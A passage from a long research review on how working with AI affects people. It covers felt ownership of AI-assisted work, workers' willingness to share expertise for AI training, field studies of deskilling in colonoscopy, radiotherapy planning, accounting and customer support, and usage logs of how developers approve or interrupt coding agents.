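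A direct test would randomly assign lawyers to write their own contracts, correct AI drafts, or pass on AI drafts unread. After a year, all three groups would write one contract and review another without AI. If the lawyers who corrected drafts did as well as those who wrote their own, oversight would be enough to preserve skill. If they did no better than those who passed drafts on unread, correcting drafts would have protected clients without preserving the lawyers' skill.

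## Experiments on felt ownership and willingness to share expertise

Even if a lawyer loses no skill while correcting AI drafts, she may stop thinking of the contracts as hers and may not want the tool to learn from her corrections. Researchers have studied both reactions in experiments, mostly by giving people a short task and asking how they felt about the result or what they would let others do with it.

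### Control without ownership

In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), 800 adults from the online survey platform Prolific prepared for a negotiation. They represented a fictional aid organisation that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp. The militia member who controlled the camp wanted his guards to run the distribution and his men to get some of the food. Participants had 15 minutes to work through 15 documents totalling about 7,000 words. They then lost access to the documents and the AI, and answered questions about the case using whatever notes, chats and analyses they had kept.

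The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. The first group had only the documents and a notepad, and the second also had a chatbot. The third had the chatbot and an analysis that AI had already completed, under headings that professional negotiators use, such as shared ground and red lines. The fourth started with the same headings, left empty, and AI filled in the analysis as participants discussed the case with the chatbot.

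All participants then answered questions on a seven-point scale. The questions on decision agency covered whether participants had controlled how they prepared, could choose what to use or ignore, and felt constrained by the system. The questions on psychological ownership covered whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for it and whether it reflected their own reasoning.

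| Condition | People | Decision agency | Psychological ownership | Key points covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 181 | 5.04 | 5.91 | 27% |
| Chatbot | 260 | 5.11 | 5.52 | 29% |
| Chatbot and completed analysis | 206 | 5.12 | 5.23 | 30% |
| Chatbot and analysis built up in conversation | 153 | 5.11 | 5.10 | 33% |

People with AI felt as much in control as people without it, and their answers covered slightly more of the case. But their sense of ownership was lower by about 0.6 points on average, or 0.42 standard deviations. Ownership was also lower in the two groups with a structured analysis than in the group with only a chatbot. It was lowest on average among people who built up their analysis in conversation, though their difference from those who received a completed analysis could easily be due to chance. Even their average was above 4, the middle of the scale, so they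 mostly agreed that the preparation was theirs.

Agency scores may have stayed steady partly because the questions were not sensitive enough to detect a change. Even participants with no AI to constrain them scored only 5.04, perhaps because everyone was working under time pressure in an unfamiliar program. Nearly half of the participants had no negotiating experience, and none had to deal with the camp commander after the exercise. More than half of those who entered the study did not finish it or did not meet its criteria. Completion rates also differed between conditions, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

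### Why choosing what the AI does is not enough

Ma and colleagues explain the result with a theory by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in which people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it intimately or investing themselves in it. A participant controls what the chatbot works on when she asks it where the two sides agree. But the chatbot reads the documents, finds the overlap and writes it down, so she gets to know the material less well and puts less of herself into the work. Likewise, a lawyer who tells her tool to exclude data breaches from the liability cap has made the most important decision in the contract, but she may not feel that she wrote it, just as a client who gave his lawyer the same instruction would not.

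Investing oneself must involve more than working hard, because participants with AI reported about as much mental effort as those without, and the people who received a completed analysis reported the most. Those participants may have spent that effort understanding the AI's reasoning instead of developing their own.

*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a survey in which people compared two tasks they had done with AI, also links ownership to who led the process. One respondent who had reviewed the AI's output said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another found even an imperfect output useful to disagree with. The lawyer might therefore feel that only the clause she rewrote is hers, out of all thirty pages.

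Felt ownership is also a poor guide to skill, because people can be proud of work they could not have produced alone. Respondents to the survey said they could definitely have done the task without AI in 63% of cases where they felt little ownership, but only 42% of cases where they felt a lot. Perhaps people hand over tasks they find easy and dull, and stay closely involved when AI helps them do something new.

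### Ownership of text and code

Earlier research on AI-written text distinguished feeling like an author from claiming to be one. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant wrote people's postcards. The senders felt little ownership of the messages but did not name the AI as the author, which the researchers called the "AI ghostwriter effect". The paper also describes a study in which people felt less ownership when AI acted as the writer than when it acted as the editor, and AI is the writer in most jobs that consist of overseeing it.

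Programming students seem more willing to give AI credit. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% among students without it. Only 2 of the 29 ChatGPT users claimed sole authorship, and 11 would have named ChatGPT as the main author or a co-author. Of the 26 students without AI, 13 claimed sole authorship and 13 would have credited Google in some way. These differences are large enough to be convincing even with 55 students, but professionals who are paid to deliver code may feel differently about it than students do.

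Small amounts of help can also reduce felt ownership. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked 176 people to write an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach. The AI offered at most one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. On a seven-point scale, felt ownership was about 1 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The type of document may explain some of the difference, because people may feel more attached to an email than to a business proposal however they write it.

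The same experiment gives better evidence on how to restore ownership, because it compared people writing the same kinds of text. Half the participants got suggestions based on a sample of their own writing, and they felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others. They also put more AI text into their documents, by about five percentage points. A software company could therefore make workers feel more ownership of their text while they wrote less of it themselves.

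Other ways of restoring ownership require more from the worker. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* found that people can feel more ownership when the software gets them to write longer instructions. Ma and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which people who wrote a draft and then asked AI to refine it felt more ownership than those who used AI's content passively. The lawyer could draft the liability clause herself before looking at the tool's version, which might also help her keep her skill.

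### Does ownership affect how carefully people check?

If the lawyer no longer felt that a contract was hers, she might well read it less carefully or hand over more of the next one to the AI. None of these experiments tested either effect, and I found no direct test elsewhere.

The nearest evidence comes from *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), which compared goals people wrote for themselves with goals AI wrote for them. People felt less ownership of the AI's goals and less commitment to them, even though they were of higher quality. Those who felt more ownership at the start were more likely to act on their goals later. However, some people may have cared more about their goals from the beginning, which would explain both their sense of ownership and their later action. Starting work on a goal is also very different from checking a long document for a missing exception.

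The negotiation experiment recorded some checking but did not analyze whether it was related to ownership. Of participants' messages, 2.4% asked the AI to check, correct, defend or support a claim, and 52 of the 481 people who used the assistant sent at least one such message. The share of users who did so was highest in the group with the lowest average ownership (14%, compared with 8% and 10% in the other AI groups). This does not support the idea that low ownership makes people careless, but the numbers are small and that group also sent more messages. People could also check claims by opening the case documents themselves.

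Low ownership might even help with checking. Writers tend to overlook faults in their own work and defend it against criticism, so a lawyer may be more critical of a draft that feels like somebody else's. Checking a contract closely may also increase the lawyer's sense of ownership, because it is one way of getting to know the contract. A correlation between ownership and careful checking would therefore be weak evidence that ownership improves checking.

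Researchers could test whether felt ownership helps lawyers catch errors by giving them the same draft in either their own style or a generic one, with the same errors planted in both. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that the lawyers would feel more ownership of the version in their own style, even though they had done no more work on it. If they caught more errors in that version, ownership would probably be part of the reason. If they caught fewer, they might have trusted the draft because the prose was familiar.

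### Sharing expertise with people and with AI

A worker might object to AI reusing her expertise for reasons that would also apply to a colleague reusing it, such as a client's privacy. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated these reasons from objections to AI itself by varying who would receive the expertise. Its 61 participants worked full-time in management, sales, marketing or human resources, and each completed a simulated task from their own field. In the human resources task, an employee complained privately about a manager and asked that the complaint not be filed or disclosed.

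Participants wrote down how they would handle the situation, explained their reasoning and discussed it with two simulated colleagues. An AI model then turned all of this into an "agent skill", a set of knowledge and instructions that an AI agent can follow when it does similar work. After correcting the result, participants decided whether their organisation could store the material for reuse. The researchers told 30 of them that AI systems would reuse it and the other 31 that human professionals would.

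Twenty-three of the 30 (76.7%) agreed to reuse by AI, and 30 of the 31 (96.8%) agreed to reuse by people. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2.6% of the time if the recipient made no difference (p = .026). The result is fragile, because if one more person had agreed to reuse by AI, the p-value would have been about .053, above the usual .05 threshold. But the results were broadly similar for a second decision, about contributing to a real repository.

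People who agreed to share could choose which of six types of material to release. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human recipients for any type, and conclude that the recipient mainly affects whether workers share, not what they share. This goes further than the evidence, because the rates were lower for AI in all six categories and 61 people are too few to rule out sizeable differences in any of them. The largest gap was for written reasoning, which 67% released to AI and 87% to people.

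Participants in both groups were similarly worried that others would use their knowledge out of context. Those sharing with AI expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise (4.07 versus 3.10 on a seven-point scale) and more control over how others interpreted it. Five of them mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one person in the other group. Participants sharing with AI were about half as likely to mention helping others. One participant liked sharing advice with coworkers and trainees but was hesitant to share it with AI tools.

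Song and colleagues also asked how seven safeguards would change people's willingness to contribute, on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much more willing.

- Being credited when others reused their knowledge averaged 6.07 among people sharing with AI and 4.97 among those sharing with humans.
- Being able to review, correct, restrict or withdraw their contribution averaged 6.03 and 5.26.
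- Specific consent, payment, expert oversight of high-stakes uses, and promises not to use the material to evaluate or replace workers also averaged above 4 in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

The difference for credit remains statistically significant after adjusting for the comparison of seven safeguards, but the difference for control does not. Some participants wanted to stay anonymous, so credit need not mean naming people publicly. Participants did not have to give anything up to get a safeguard, so their ratings can't show which one an employer should offer first.

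Participants had spent about an hour on an invented problem for $10, so they had less to lose than an employee handing over ten years of experience. They could also choose whether to share their expertise, which workers may be unable to do when an employer records them automatically, as in Meta's collection of its employees' activity.

### Learning that work records can train AI

Cullen and colleagues tested whether workers become less willing to share when they learn how AI is trained. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific and showed each of them one of two videos, about two minutes long. Both videos described AI that could handle difficult customers, file expense reports and prepare slides. Only one explained that AI can learn these skills from recordings of people at work, and that employers own those recordings. Workers then said how willing they would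 be to share several kinds of information with their employers.

| What the employer would get | Unwilling after the general video | Unwilling after the video about training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recorded demonstration of skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Detailed documentation of work | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Additional monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Work-related messages from personal accounts | 18.2% | 23.9% |
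| Work-related prompts from personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 24.0% |

The last two rows cover only the roughly 60% of workers who said they had such information. Only the documentation row shows a statistically significant difference on its own. On an index that averages the answers, unwillingness rose from 12.8% to 17.2%, a relative increase of 35%. In the bargaining model, workers who lose nothing by hiding their knowledge may hide all of it. Workers in the survey also lost nothing by refusing, yet for each request at least three-quarters of the informed workers did not say they were unwilling.

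Some of the effect may also come from the video's tone. It warned workers that an AI could keep using their expertise after they left, and that the AI's owner could share their skills with anyone. An employer's privacy notice would probably alarm them less.

Cullen and colleagues also asked people how they would behave under monitoring. The video about training had no clear effect on whether they said they would work more slowly or less well. The share who said they would use monitored channels and shared folders less rose from 18% to 23%, but this difference could be due to chance.

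Stated intentions like these are weak evidence of what people would do, so the researchers added a test based on the participants' own work. People on Prolific earn money by answering surveys, and AI models can now imitate survey respondents. After the general video, 95% agreed to let the researchers use their answers to develop such a model, compared with 92% after the video about training. The researchers also asked how much participants would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey to train the model. Those who saw the video about training asked for $63 and those who saw the general video asked for $49, a difference that could be due to chance.

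Half of the participants also read a reminder that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high. Among people who had seen the general video, those who read the reminder asked for $37, compared with $49 for those who didn't. The difference may be partly chance, but the bargaining model predicts a lower price when one person's records can replace another's.

Song and colleagues mention a field experiment in a later version of the paper. This is probably the study of 971 Prolific participants that the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes. Half of the participants again watched a video explaining that AI can learn from records of their behaviour, including their survey answers. In this group, 41% turned down a $10 bonus to avoid sharing their past survey data, compared with 25% of those who saw a similar video without the explanation. The informed group was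 also less willing to take future surveys at the existing pay rate.

This is much stronger evidence than the answers about employers, because people gave up real money to protect a source of income. But sharing survey answers is different from sharing professional expertise, and a person on Prolific has no manager who might notice a refusal. Even without the explanation, 25% refused, five times the share in the 2025 survey, whose question did not mention payment. How researchers ask the question may therefore matter as much as what people know about AI.

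### What workers would give up for control

Many workers accept that their employer owns the records of how they work before they learn how AI is trained. Half of those who saw the general video in the 2025 survey agreed that paying for their work should give the employer rights to what they produce, including recordings of how they do it, while 14% disagreed. The video about training nearly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, from 5.8% to 11.3%, but most people's views changed little.

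Cullen and colleagues also asked whether workers would accept lower pay in return for limits on their employer. The informed group was 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring or storing data about individual work, and 3% more likely to do so for a ban on automating the core of their job. The draft gives no margin of error for either figure.

Only the informed workers gave their views on who should control the records. About 70% favoured the right to sell their own data individually according to the draft's text, or 64% according to its chart. The chart also shows 46% support each for collective ownership and for a ban on using work data to develop AI. Much of this support was weak. About 69% would not have changed their pay in either direction for individual ownership, and the average worker would have given up 2.1% of salary for it, 1.1% for collective ownership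 and 0.5% for the ban.

The workers chose between these policies after reading only a few sentences about each. The description of individual ownership said that they could refuse, or agree a price with their employer, but not that colleagues' sales could drive that price down. Workers who knew this might prefer collective ownership, or might still prefer to decide for themselves and accept a lower price.

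## Field studies of skill where AI is in daily use

Autor's trial was long for an experiment, but its patent lawyers used AI for only three months. Field studies can follow people for longer, or study people who have already relied on a system for years. However, a change in patients, workload or staff in these studies can be mistaken for a change in skill.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen while she looks.

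In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the tool switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly three months before and three months after the tool arrived, excluding the first 100 at each centre to give doctors time to get used to it.

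| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

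In the later months, doctors found adenomas about 3 percentage points more often with AI than without it. Even with AI, they found them about 3 points less often than before it was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because using it on some days may make doctors worse on the days they work without it.

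### Other explanations for the fall

The centres were also examining different patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose by 74%. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference to the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

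Detection fell by 12 and 8 points at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and by about 4 points and 1 point at the others. This pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high rates to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed. It could also be that the best doctors had the most skill to lose.

Lack of practice is a poor explanation, because the doctors still performed 648 examinations without AI in the later period, compared with 795 before. When they used AI, they still steered the camera and watched the screen. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. They argue this to rule out a general drift in skill over time, but it also makes rapid forgetting less plausible.

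A change in attention is easier to believe. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. A doctor who had stopped searching the edges of the screen could presumably recover the habit much faster than one who had forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

### Colonoscopy studies since then

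In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI altogether. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

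| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. The less experienced ones did better with AI, but most of their apparent lasting gain came from a change in who did the examinations. Three of them, who had found fewer polyps than the group average from the start, did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. After accounting for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change from the first phase to the last. These doctors had also gained about 17 months of experience between those phases, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

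The trial does not refute the Polish result. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. It also tested them after AI was withdrawn, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary.

A Japanese study had a setup closer to the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues) followed endoscopists at one hospital for three years, with AI in half of the examination units. In the units without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others showed no significant change. Three years of ordinary experience might have offset some harm from AI, but a drop as large as the Polish one should still have been noticeable.

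Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese group answers that these cancers averaged about two centimetres, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients examined with and without AI probably differed. The dispute matters for measuring skill because a doctor can raise her adenoma detection rate by finding more tiny growths without getting better at finding dangerous ones.

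A much larger American study had the comparison group that the Polish one lacked. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 veterans' facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. This makes it unlikely that the benefits seen in trials come only from doctors getting worse without AI. But the reported results don't show how doctors who had used AI performed without it. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results among doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six endoscopists.

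These later studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely than a temporary lapse in attention or a change in patients. A temporary lapse would still be a concern for a hospital that uses AI only on some days, because patients seen on the other days could get less attentive care.

### A year in radiation oncology

Skill can fade more in radiotherapy treatment planning, because AI can produce the whole first draft of a plan. Ehsan and colleagues followed the first year of an AI planning tool, which they call RadPlan, at a North American hospital system with five sites. Their 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked.

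They describe early gains, then unnoticed changes in habits, then loss of skill and, finally, threats to professional identity. The kind of evidence differs for each stage.

| Stage | What the researchers or the hospital observed | What participants said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early gains | Planning was 15% faster and plans were slightly better | They felt more confident |
| Changes in habits | A dosimetrist who used to make three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two | Their instincts felt duller; one senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting" |
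| Loss of skill, from about six months | In an informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists took longer than they used to when planning without AI | By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at manual planning |
| Threats to identity | The hospital did not start treating clinicians as interchangeable during the study | They feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers" |

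The evidence is weaker for the more serious claims. The researchers saw the dosimetrist consider fewer alternatives, but stopping early may be sensible when the first plan is good, and her plans stayed within acceptable limits. The informal exercise is the only direct test of unaided performance, and the paper reports neither the times nor an earlier measurement to compare them with. The paper does establish that experienced specialists felt they were losing something, but people can misjudge in either direction whether their performance has declined.

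Experience affected how people used the tool. One senior doctor ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, but less experienced staff sometimes trusted its plans even in complex cases. Like the trainee lawyer, a junior dosimetrist has little to judge the AI's draft against.

During the year, the researchers also added a panel to RadPlan that showed which colleagues had made or changed earlier decisions, and why. Participants said seeing others override the AI made them less inclined to accept its plans automatically and helped them keep their manual skills sharp. The panel may well have helped, but adding it changed the tool partway through the study.

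### Safeguards the clinicians proposed

Some participants had already started to protect their skills. One made at least one plan a week without AI. A physicist had the team guess RadPlan's output before running it, and the person who came closest won a coffee. Guessing takes almost no time, and it should also reduce anchoring because people commit to an answer before they see RadPlan's.

Ehsan and colleagues worked with participants to turn such habits into a framework with three steps.

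- Staff first look for warning signs, such as approving a plan instantly or without writing down a reason.
- A warning sign then triggers a check, such as a review with the AI switched off or a second clinician's approval.
- Staff rebuild skills through regular manual practice, using some of the time that AI saves.

The framework also includes a list of tasks that the hospital should not automate and a right to override the AI without penalty. Many of these measures would slow work down. When a physicist argued for manual practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

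The clinicians responded by presenting skill preservation as quality control. One doctor recorded a weekly manual session as a check on the AI. Another said that a team had recorded 23 violations of radiation dose limits that staff caught in one month and the AI missed, and had used its records to prevent a staff cut. The same records could also help improve the AI, and participants wanted it to learn from their overrides. Records that protect jobs this year could therefore help automate them later, as the Codifier's Curse predicts.

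Nobody has shown that the framework preserves skill. Ehsan and colleagues evaluated it in two workshops, where seven healthcare workers and ten software workers applied it to scenarios. The participants found it useful and described the results they expected, but the researchers did not measure anyone's unaided performance before and after they used it.

### Accountants who lost their software

The clearest failure involved software that was not generative AI. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied the accounting firm mentioned earlier, whose staff could no longer carry out one process without automated software. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the process was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of assets such as buildings and machines. When the firm removed the software during a major reorganisation, the accountants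 could not do the work, which caused serious problems for clients.

In an invented example, a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes it off evenly over ten years. After four years it is worth €60,000 in the accounts. The client then sells it for €50,000, so the accounts must show a loss of €10,000. With automated software, the accountant enters the sale and the program calculates and records the loss. After years of this, she may forget which entries the program makes, and would then struggle to notice a wrong one.

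Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a vicious circle. As people rely more on software, they become complacent, meaning they assume all is well without checking. They then pay less attention to what the software is doing, to whether the results are right and to maintaining their own competence. Their skills fade, which leaves them more dependent on the software. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things."

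Workers may not notice that they have lost a skill because they never have to attempt the task alone. Managers can miss it too, because correct accounts look the same whether or not the accountant understands them. The firm's complacency was organisational as well as individual. Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* reports that the firm didn't realise what its staff could no longer do until it removed the system. Having staff do the accounts by hand for an afternoon might have revealed the problem much earlier.

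The case study covers one firm, and the researchers reconstructed what had happened there because they had not tested the accountants' skills before automation. They also count failure to develop a skill as skill erosion, so some of the accountants may never have learned the process. Professional accountants reviewed the researchers' explanation, which is evidence that it is plausible but not that such erosion is common. The study doesn't show whether automating was a bad decision for the firm, since years of savings could have outweighed one painful transition.

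### Customer support during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found the opposite in their study of 5,179 customer support agents, described earlier. The assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Novices gained the most, while *Managing the Human Fallback* notes small declines in the quality of the most skilled agents' work.

When the assistant failed, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The improvement was larger among those who had followed its suggestions more closely. If the agents had only been copying replies, their speed should have returned to its old level during the outages.

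An outage is a better test of unaided performance than a workshop exercise because agents do their ordinary work and don't choose when to do it alone. Like the Polish study, it also measures performance while AI is still part of their routine. But speed is only part of an agent's skill. The assistant had also drawn on the conversations of successful agents, so novices could learn from it what the best agents already knew. The outage result is therefore good evidence that relying on AI doesn't always prevent learning, but weaker evidence that experts keep their skills.

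*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found that AI helped the weakest agents most. Customer ratings rose most for the agents with the lowest initial ratings and fell for those with the highest. The best agents may have accepted AI suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves, which would lower their ratings without any loss of skill. The study leaves long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

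### Tutors who oversaw a learning assistant

Overseers who keep their skills may stop using them if the work is dull or seems pointless. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried to improve an oversight job by changing the software. They spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI assistant to work through exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on how the AI should have behaved.

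Faas and colleagues attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. They found that the tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but thought the reviews were repetitive, felt cut off from the students and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons." In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes.

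| Change | What improved | What did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A filter for choosing conversations | Tutors could focus on more interesting ones | The work was still repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors felt more of a community | Ratings of connection to others did not rise for most tutors |
| Comments on the tutors' feedback | Tutors valued hearing how they were doing | They wanted comments sooner and more often |
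| A button to save conversations for later | One tutor used it to get advice from colleagues | It attracted little discussion |
| Messages to students | Tutors could respond to specific problems | Students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| One update to the AI based on tutors' feedback | Tutors saw more purpose in the work | They still doubted that later comments had any effect |

The tutors' ratings of mastery, which covers understanding the AI, the job and one's own performance, rose for seven of the eight and stayed the same for the other. The study had few participants and no comparison group, and all six changes were introduced together, so it can't show which change was responsible. The tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, at the end of a busy term. The researchers did not measure whether tutors caught more errors or kept their knowledge of statistics, so the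 tutors may have found the job more satisfying without becoming more effective at it.

An interface could not fix two of the problems. Tutors wanted their comments to change the AI regularly, but the lecturer had decided to check the quality of the comments first. Tutors also contradicted one another, because nobody had decided exactly how the AI should behave. An interface could have shown them where they disagreed, but somebody in charge of the course still had to choose the standard.

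Some tutors liked the work because they learned from it, and one said it made him reflect on how he helped his own students. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn from the AI may come to judge it by what it has taught them. For example, a tutor who accepted the assistant's mistaken explanation of a statistical test might approve the same mistake in every later conversation. The customer support agents were at less risk because customers could still object to a bad answer.

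### How much practice remained

The cases differ greatly in how much of the task people still did themselves.

| Workers | Practice that remained | Unaided performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polish endoscopists | Nearly half of examinations without AI; they searched for growths themselves in all of them | Detection fell, for disputed reasons |
| Norwegian endoscopists | They searched for growths themselves throughout the phase with AI | No clear change after AI was gone |
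| Radiation planners | They reviewed and adjusted AI plans, and made fewer by hand | Some said they had become slower |
| Accountants | Little or none of the calculation that the software automated | They could not do the process |
| Customer support agents | They handled every chat and could edit or reject suggestions | Faster than before AI, even during outages |
| Tutors | They taught and graded every week besides overseeing the AI | Not measured |

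The accountants practiced the least and lost the most skill, while the support agents took part in every conversation and improved. This fits the idea that people keep skills they continue to use. But the six cases differ in too many other ways to show how much practice is enough. The accountants had relied on their software for years, while the endoscopists and planners had used AI for months. Many of the agents were also novices with a lot to learn, whereas the Polish endoscopists were all experts.

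The Polish study fits the pattern least well, and it is directly relevant to the safeguards. Its endoscopists worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, far more often than the one plan a week or monthly drill that radiation planners favoured. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, regular work without it may not be enough to keep people alert, and drills would also need to test people's performance. If the extra patients caused the fall, the result is not evidence against drills, and the accountants' case remains a good reason to hold them.

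## Usage records and the pace at which decisions are handed over

How much practice workers keep depends partly on how much they hand over to AI, and AI companies can track that handover in their logs. A log can show that a developer let an agent run for forty minutes without interrupting it, but not whether she was watching closely.

Delegation can go through four steps, each of which leaves different records.

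| Step | What the lawyer's tool might do | Records that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI suggests | Propose a liability clause for her to use or ignore | Suggestions accepted, edited or rejected |
| AI acts after approval | Ask before it changes the clause | Approvals and refusals |
| AI acts unless stopped | Change the clause while she can watch | Automatic approvals, interruptions, length of uninterrupted work |
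| AI acts, and review comes later or never | Finish and send the contract overnight | Later reviews and reversals, actions with no sign of a human |

People can skip steps or go back, and the lawyer might let the tool renumber clauses overnight but write the liability cap herself. The steps also describe only who acts first, so they leave out how well anyone checks. She keeps little decision agency if she approves every change without reading it, but a good deal if she watches an agent work and stops it at the right moment.

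Usage records don't show people steadily handing over more to AI. Anthropic sorts conversations into automation, where a person gives Claude a task to complete, and augmentation, where the two work on it together. According to Anthropic (2026), automation fell to 45% of use on its Claude.ai website in November 2025 and augmentation rose to 52%. In September 2025, Anthropic put automation at 77% of use by businesses that build Claude into their own software, compared with about 50% on the website. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations. But a chat log usually ends before the person does anything with the answer, so it can't show how much of the answer they changed.

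### Approvals and interruptions

Coding agents leave better records because they act inside the program that keeps the log. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude, including sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent, Claude, run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often. They stopped Claude in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

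Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve or refuse each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This could be a better use of limited attention, because most actions are harmless. A developer who no longer has to approve fifty requests to read files has more attention left to notice that the agent is rewriting the wrong module. If experienced users were giving up oversight, they would probably approve more actions automatically and interrupt less.

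The shift toward automatic approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions only under rather extreme assumptions. If sessions in both modes have the same number of turns, and experience doesn't change how often people interrupt within a mode, users would have to interrupt in 21% of turns with automatic approval and 1% with manual approval to produce the rise from 5% to 9%. If the real difference is smaller, something else changed too. Users may have become better at spotting trouble, or they may have given the agent harder tasks that needed more help, which Anthropic acknowledges.

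Heavy users may also have worked differently from the start. The data on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Part of the difference between 20% and 40% may therefore reflect differences between enthusiasts and casual users rather than changes that come with experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave less weight to the interruptions, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. Experienced users still let more than nine turns in ten run without interruption.

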